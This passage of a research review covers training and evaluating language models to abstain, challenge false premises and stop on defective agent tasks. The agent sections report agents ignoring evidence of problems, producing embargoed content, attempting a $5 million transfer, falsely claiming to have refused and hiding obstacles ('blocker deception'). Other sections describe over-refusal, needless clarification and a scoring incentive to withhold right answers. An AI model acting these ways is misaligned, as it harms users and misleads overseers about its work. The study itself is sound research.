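| The same, with no reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
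| Qwen2.5-32B, with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

With training, abstention rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and correct explanations from 0.6% to 55.1%. Putting five examples in the untrained model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, achieved most of this improvement, so the untrained model without examples is a weak baseline. A larger model with the same kind of prompt explained what was wrong with more questions than Abstain-R1 did, answered more questions correctly and refused fewer answerable ones. The training is mainly useful to a developer who needs a small model.

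The reward for explaining, the method's main novelty, added only five percentage points. Fine-tuning mattered far more. Without it, only 13% of the model's abstentions came with a correct explanation, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1. The untrained model almost never explained a defect, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen, which fits the GRPO calculation above. The judge used in training made this worse. In a sample of maths explanations, it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted, so many good explanations would have earned 0.3.

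Abstain-R1's training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on them. But accuracy reached 67.5% when the same training left out unanswerable questions. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers, 10 fewer wrong answers and 20 more refusals per 100 answerable questions.

The gain in accuracy was also uneven. In maths, the subject used for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 71.2%, and the model almost never refused a sound problem. In fact-checking, accuracy fell from 28.0% to 24.5%, and the model said "I don't know" to half of the sound questions, slightly more than before training. On questions of world knowledge, needless refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0%.

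This balance depends strongly on the reward. Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model explained 63.8% of defects but refused 36.2% of sound questions, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%, below its starting point.

### Giving credit for a conditional answer

A model can sometimes do most of the work despite a missing detail. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rewarded five kinds of response to such problems. Applied to the undefined *y*, their scale looks like this:

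| Response | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "What is *y*?" | Asks | 1.0 |
| "About 0.618 + *y*" | Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 |
| "This can't be solved as stated." | Abstains | 0.3 |
| "Assuming *y* is 0, about 0.618." | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| "About 0.618." | Fabricates silently | −1.0 |

To create the flawed training problems, they mapped how each fact in a sound problem leads to the answer, then removed a fact the solution needs or made it vague. These problems made up about 30% of the training mix. They compared their reward with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and the "I don't know" reward from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

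| Qwen3-8B, by reward | Score on 274 problems with gaps | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Five behaviours | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

The score in the second column is based on the same ranking of behaviours as the reward, so a three-point lead over the "I don't know" reward is weak evidence of more useful responses. The smaller loss on school maths is stronger evidence. During training, abstention appeared quickly, while asking for clarification and giving conditional answers developed more slowly.

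The share of defective problems matters at least as much as the scale. In shorter runs, increasing that share from 10% to 50% raised the score on problems with gaps from 28 to 53, but lowered the score on school maths from 92.5% to 82.1% and on competition maths from 63.3% to 52.6%.

Penalising every stated assumption is a mistake outside mathematics. If a parent writes that a three-year-old "weighs 30", a good response assumes pounds and says so, but this reward would score it below a refusal. The reward also gives full marks for asking a clarifying question without checking whether the user's reply would help, because Tong and colleagues trained the model only on single responses.

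### Training on false premises

Wang and colleagues designed DEDUCE, short for "detect, devise, correct", to handle the false and contradictory claims in MisFactQA. One test question says that William Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1976, then asks why he won the Chemistry prize in 1977. He actually won the Chemistry prize in 1976. DEDUCE works in three stages:

1. The model splits the question into separate claims, checks each one against its own knowledge and looks for contradictions between them.
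2. It drafts a plan for the response, criticises the plan and settles any disagreement.
3. It follows the plan, correcting both errors before explaining that Lipscomb won for his work on boranes, a group of boron compounds.

One version runs these stages as a series of prompts. The other uses supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, to teach a model to imitate the results. GPT-4o supplied the examples of detecting errors, and Qwen2.5-14B supplied the corrected responses. The researchers kept only the corrected responses that received top marks.

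| MisFactQA: misled / corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52% / 43% | 57% / 36% | 72% / 26% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23% / 65% | 15% / 74% | 39% / 54% |
| DEDUCE, prompts | 18% / 71% | 11% / 79% | 20% / 64% |
| DEDUCE, fine-tuned | 21% / 75% | 11% / 82% | 27% / 67% |

"Misled" means that the model accepted or ignored the error. The fine-tuned models corrected slightly more errors than the prompted ones, but two of them were misled slightly more often, so the main benefit of fine-tuning is avoiding the long series of prompts. Planning the response helped more than summarising the errors. For Llama, removing the plan from the prompted version lowered accuracy from 70% to 45%, while removing the summary lowered it only to 66%.

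DEDUCE checks claims from memory, so it can't catch an error about a fact the model never learned. The test on FalseQA included 213 sound questions, but Wang and colleagues didn't report accuracy on them separately, so their results don't show how often the trained models objected to true premises.

*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning for questions about images. One model picked out a fact in a photograph and wrote a caption around it, and another wrote a question that assumed either that fact or a false replacement. A photograph of two dogs, for example, might come with a question about where the three dogs are sitting. The 13 types of premise included objects, numbers, emotions and common sense.

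They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the questions, then used GRPO with separate rewards for format, answer and reasoning. A judge model scored whether the reasoning was relevant and supported the conclusion, so that a model would get less credit for reaching the right verdict by accident.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the premise correctly | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Share of its objections that were right | 84.0% | 86.2% |
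| Share of the premises it accepted that were true | 70.9% | 74.9% |

These figures are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of true and false premises. If so, the model caught about 70% of the false ones after training, up from 64%, and objected to about 11% of the true ones, down from 12%. The improvement is modest, but it didn't come from objecting more to everything. Li and colleagues didn't report results after fine-tuning alone, so we don't know how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

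Both projects also tested short, standalone questions. Chen and colleagues found that models often accept a false premise in a longer writing task even when they correct it in a standalone question.

### Outdated facts and conflicting documents

Few experiments have trained models to handle outdated information, and the clearest results concern retrieved documents. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on 862 questions with retrieved documents, some outdated or conflicting. The models learned to judge each document, name the type of conflict and then either answer with citations or give a fixed refusal.

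On 736 new questions, 128 of which the documents couldn't answer, the trained models were much better than the untrained ones at deciding when to refuse. Their F1 for refusals was at least 0.83 with every prompt, while the untrained models never exceeded 0.43. Writing out judgments accounts for part of the improvement, since training on the final responses alone worked less well with a short prompt.

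But the models did not reliably get better at choosing the right answer when one existed. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the share of responses that chose it rose in seven and fell or stayed the same in five, which is about what chance would produce. The refusal results may also overstate how well the method works. All 128 unanswerable test questions came from a collection that also supplied refusals for training, so the models could have learned to recognise its style.

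This training doesn't cover a user whose belief is out of date, and Mishra and colleagues deliberately left out conflicts between documents and a model's memory. Two other projects teach related skills. *Engram Injection* (2026) trains a model to prefer an old fact before the date of a change and the new fact afterwards. If a user's favourite colour changes from blue to green, the training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, favouring blue before the change and green after it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses written critiques of answers to teach a model what it could have known on a given date.

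Dates deserve this attention because models sometimes give an outdated fact even when they have learned the current one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" often produces the newer answer. Phan and Nguyen report that a one-line date recovered it in 61 to 81% of such cases in four open models. For these facts, training would only have to teach the model to use what it has already learned.

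Other developers leave the answering model as it is. *ConflictRAG* (2026) adds a small classifier that looks for contradictions between retrieved documents. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks each new document against those already stored and has the user resolve any conflict. Leaving the model unchanged may be safer where documents change often, because nobody has to retrain it.

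### Correcting a user who is right

A model trained to look for false premises may find them where there are none. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a multiple-choice question is what kind of clothing is illegal in the United States, and the correct option is that most clothing is legal except for certain masks. DEDUCE still labeled as false the premise that any type of clothing is illegal, but it picked the correct option.

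*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* measured how often models wrongly reject true premises, using four sets of questions. The methods it compared were mostly prompts, with one fine-tuned model. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises did worse on questions whose premises were true. The weak point was checking facts, because models tended to reject any claim they couldn't confirm. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false premises but also 67% of true ones. Letting it reason first made it reject even more true premises.

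False premises are also much rarer in real use than in these tests. In a sample of 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots, about 13% contained one. On simpler factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of false premises and 26% of true ones. If 1,000 users each asked a question with one premise, and 130 of those premises were false, a model with those rates would rightly correct about 120 users and wrongly correct about 226, so about two-thirds of its corrections would be mistakes.

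This model does more good than harm, compared with one that never objects, only if a missed false premise is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful correction (226 ÷ 120). That may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for trivia. The study weighted both errors equally, which is why plain answering scored best overall.

Models rarely object to true premises unless something prompts them to. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test with conversations about images, they did so only about 1% of the time. The danger of false objections therefore comes mainly from instructions and training that make a model look for errors.

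Hypothetical and fictional premises need different treatment. One question in MisFactQA is which movements of dragons, dancing among the clouds, inspired the invention of Mandarin, and the target response is that no dragons were involved. This correction is reasonable if the user is serious, but unhelpful if the user is writing a legend. A developer can train on pairs in which the same claim appears once as a fact and once inside a story or after "suppose that", and reward correction only when the claim is presented as fact. Without such pairs, a model can earn the full reward by correcting any sentence that mentions dragons, regardless of context.

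### When the news is newer than the model

A true premise can look false to a model if it concerns an event that happened after the model's training. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly, but 49% of the newest ones.

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists several events that were new to some models, including Chelsea's victory in football's 2025 Club World Cup. Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in July 2025 to win their second title. Suppose a user mentions this result and asks a model how many times Chelsea have now won the competition. The model has no search tool, and its training ended in 2024, so its training data covers only the first title.

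| Response | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Chelsea didn't win in 2025. They have one title." | Worst: it is false, and it contradicts a user who is right |
| "I can't verify that." | Honest, but leaves the question unanswered |
| "Two." | Correct, but the model would say the same if the user had the result wrong |
| "Two, counting the 2025 final, which is too recent for me to confirm." | Best: it answers the question and shows which part rests on the user's word |

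A developer could reward the last response without encouraging the model to hedge everything by scoring it slightly below a plain response that is right. Suppose a plain response, which accepts or corrects the premise without a flag, earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, while the flagged response always earns 0.9. The plain response then scores higher on average only when the model is more than 95% sure, since 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A larger penalty would raise that threshold for questions where a wrong correction or a missed error could do serious harm.

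The training set would need three kinds of example. Some would describe recent events correctly, and an equal number would reverse the result, so that the model couldn't score well by always believing the user or always objecting. A third group would concern events the model knows well. If a user says that Chelsea won the 2012 Club World Cup final, for instance, the model should reply that Corinthians did.

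The model also needs today's date to recognise that an event could have happened since its training. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* distinguishes between scheduled and completed events. If a model's training data mentions a final scheduled for July 2025, the model can report the schedule, but it has no grounds for naming a winner or denying that there is one.

Training on the flagged answer also avoids fine-tuning the model on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can make it fabricate more. The user supplies the new fact, and the model adds only the earlier title, which it already knows. If the model can search, the developer should instead reward it for checking the result and then answering "Two."

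## Whether confident fabrication falls in practice, and at what cost

Most of the training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and taught them one behaviour at a time. The assistants that people use are much larger, and their developers train them for many purposes at once. Some of these assistants now guess far less than their predecessors did, though the number of useful answers lost as a result varies widely.

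### An early case from OpenAI

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as its successor.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No specific answer | 1 | 52 |

The newer model gave two fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, but it was still wrong more often than right.

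The two models may not know the same facts, so comparing their accuracy isn't enough to measure how many right answers were lost to caution. The separate run described earlier gives a better estimate, because it also tested GPT-5-mini with an instruction always to guess. Without that instruction, the model gave about six fewer right answers per 100 questions and, if it answered every question when told to guess, about 57 fewer wrong ones.

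Kalai and colleagues note that some models already score close to 100% on SimpleQA, so comparing the newest ones takes harder questions.

### Guessing in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis reported that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

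Models must answer from memory. The firm argues that memory matters even when a model can search, because choosing the right search terms takes prior knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that "MCP" stands for Model Context Protocol, for example, might look up "Multi Client Persistence".

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. The test now has 3,000 questions.

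Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the rate as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported it as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The approximate figures below follow from these rates and from the firm's published accuracy figures and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions).

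| Per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 46 |

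GPT-6.2 Astra's figures are ranges because they rest only on its rank for accuracy, which is second to Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, but it has the best net score because there were so few of those questions. Argon gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2, but also 31 fewer right ones.

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score uses a penalty of 1. Both Gemini models score higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty exceeds about 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%. At a penalty of 9, which may suit questions about drug doses, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Argon about +29. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated such a penalty, as models generally did in the *Nature* experiment.

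### Why the rate needs accuracy beside it

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain why declining to answer can be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline questions in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

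The rate can also rise while the number of wrong answers falls. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. If accuracy had risen from 62% to 70% between the two, wrong answers would have fallen slightly, from 19 to 18 per 100 questions.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the test. With the new questions, Argon's rate dropped to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Rates from before and after October 2026 are therefore not comparable.

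Artificial Analysis now counts restraint in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Kalai and colleagues had called for main scoreboards to make this kind of change, but the formula gives a very knowledgeable model an odd incentive. Suppose Fable 5.2 declined one more question per 100 that it would have answered correctly. Its accuracy would fall by 1 point, but its hallucination rate would fall from 12/21 to 12/22, or by about 2.6 points. The index would change by

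−0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.6 ≈ +0.03

so the model would gain slightly by withholding a right answer. Using the net score instead would remove this incentive.

The test does not exactly measure confident fabrication, because it has no separate category for hedged answers. A wrong answer that the model flags as a guess appears to count the same as a confident one. Because the firm corrects ambiguous or faulty questions, the results also don't show how models handle such questions.

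### How much of the change comes from training

Guessing can fall sharply from one model to the next. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, at 63%, so wrong answers fell from about 38 to 19 per 100 questions.

Fabrication also fell in Google's models. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Argon's low rate came with lower accuracy, 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the old questions. If Argon could answer at least as many of those questions correctly as the older model, it failed to give at least five right answers per 100 questions.

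These comparisons show that a large model can guess much less than its predecessor, sometimes without losing accuracy. They don't show why, because companies seldom publish the training examples and rewards they used, and a new model usually differs from the old one in many other ways. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Carbon's rate also rose with reasoning effort, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Some of the difference between two companies' models may therefore come from how long each model reasons before it answers.

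The small-model experiments remain better evidence of cause and effect. In *TruthRL*, for example, two copies of Llama differed only in the reward used to train them, and one gave less than half as many wrong answers as the other.

### Agents that should stop

An agent can cancel a flight or send money before it notices a problem with the request. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on their pairs of sound and defective tasks described earlier. On a defective task, refusing and asking for clarification both count as holding back.

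| Model | Acted on sound tasks | Held back on defective tasks | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score, but Gemini more often went ahead when it should have stopped, while Opus more often failed to complete a sound task. Some of those failures to complete a task may reflect difficulty with the work rather than excessive caution.

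The type of defect made a large difference.

| Defect | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool that the task needs | 67% |
| The request lacks a detail | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| Evidence found during the task conflicts | 28% |

In one task, the user wanted a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a presentation. The file's record listed the year as 2024, but the official registry listed the approved version as 2025. An agent should report the conflict before writing anything.

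Agents often continued with a task despite having evidence of a problem. When a defect came to light only during the task, a tool had already returned evidence of it in 74% of failures. In another case, GPT-5.4 mentioned that a document was labelled confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. These agents behaved like the reasoning models that identified a flaw in a maths problem and still gave an answer.

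Liu and colleagues sorted the responses to defective tasks by what the agent did and what it told the user:

- in 59.9%, it held back and explained or asked;
- in 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user about the problem;
- in 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting;
- in 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it had refused.

Falsely claiming to have refused is the most dangerous of these outcomes because the user has no reason to check for damage. Such claims were rare overall, but GPT-5.1 made them in about 10% of the defective tasks that involved changing something.

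Agents were no more cautious when a mistake would have consequences. They refused or asked in 63.0% of defective tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of those that only required a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Newer models are not reliably better at holding back on defective tasks. The rate at which they held back was 13 percentage points higher in newer Claude models than in older ones, and 22 points higher in newer Gemini models. It fell in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, although their newer models completed more of the sound tasks. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

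Another 2026 test, HiL-Bench by Elfeki and colleagues, focuses on incomplete instructions. According to Gulati and colleagues, it penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. It complements Liu and colleagues' test, which gives a flat refusal as much credit as a question that would let the user fix the problem.

### Obstacles the user never hears about

An agent can also run into a problem, work around it and never mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

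An agent may be missing a file it needs, just as an assistant asked for a dose may not know the patient's weight. If the agent finishes the work without the file and doesn't say so, the user receives something that looks complete and can't tell which parts lack support.

Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Since the models can report an obstacle when told to, the weakness seems to lie more in their default behaviour than in their ability to notice problems. Such instructions are easy to add, but they help only in products that include them.

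Artificial Analysis found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about code because it left out key facts more often. OpenAI says both new models use fewer tokens on demanding tasks. A push for shorter output could explain both kinds of omission, but this is only a guess.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on deceptive interactions with users, which includes a coding test and a test with a broken search tool. The search test is a good test of fabrication because a model that can't search has to admit it or make up the results. The chapter on hallucinations covers performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful for comparing two models, but they can't show how often a model fabricates in ordinary use, since users flag the conversations that went wrong.

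### New subjects and longer work

A model that learns to avoid guessing on one subject may not do so on another. In the small-model experiments, training models to state their confidence accurately worked much less well on unfamiliar subjects. Argon's 4% hallucination rate over 42 topics is more encouraging, but it covers only short factual questions.

Longer answers give a model more chances to fabricate. Suppose each claim in a legal memo has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a memo with 50 claims contains at least one false one is

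1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A model that seems very reliable on single questions could therefore produce many flawed documents. Some tests now account for this. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey and checks each finished document against its sources. A document that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The rule is strict, but it suits work in which a lawyer might file the document without checking every line.

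Asking questions late in a long task also wastes work, and Gulati and colleagues found that the waste grew steadily the later the missing detail arrived.

### What caution costs the user

Over-abstention is the easiest drawback to measure, because a tester can repeat the question and insist on an answer, as in the tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. Published accuracy and hallucination rates can't replace this test. They show that Argon left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, but not how many of those it could have answered correctly.

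Needless questions are another drawback. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking asked for unnecessary confirmation, and later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same problem. It classed this as deceptive behaviour, perhaps because asking for confirmation can look careful while delaying the work.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked questions so often. But every task in their study was missing a detail, so the results don't show how many of the questions were unnecessary.

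Some major tests don't let agents ask questions. The Intelligence Index gives 15% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, in which agents carry out office projects that would take a person weeks. Agents can't contact the user during a task, and they are instructed to record any assumptions in a closing summary and to give up only if the task is impossible. This encourages them to state their assumptions, but they gain nothing from knowing when to ask.

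People's reactions also affect whether companies will accept these drawbacks. Because raters are biased towards confident answers, as described earlier, a company could make its assistant more popular by making it sound surer than it should.

Better questions saved people time in Pranav M R and colleagues' picture study, but the study didn't establish whether people were more satisfied.

Whether a hedge helps people is separate from which answer they prefer. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A user who checks every doubtful answer makes 25 checks and catches 15 errors. A user who discards the doubtful answers avoids the same errors but loses 10 right answers, and one who ignores the warnings gains nothing. If the assistant hedged all 100 answers, a user who checked every doubtful answer would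 need 100 checks to catch all 20 errors.
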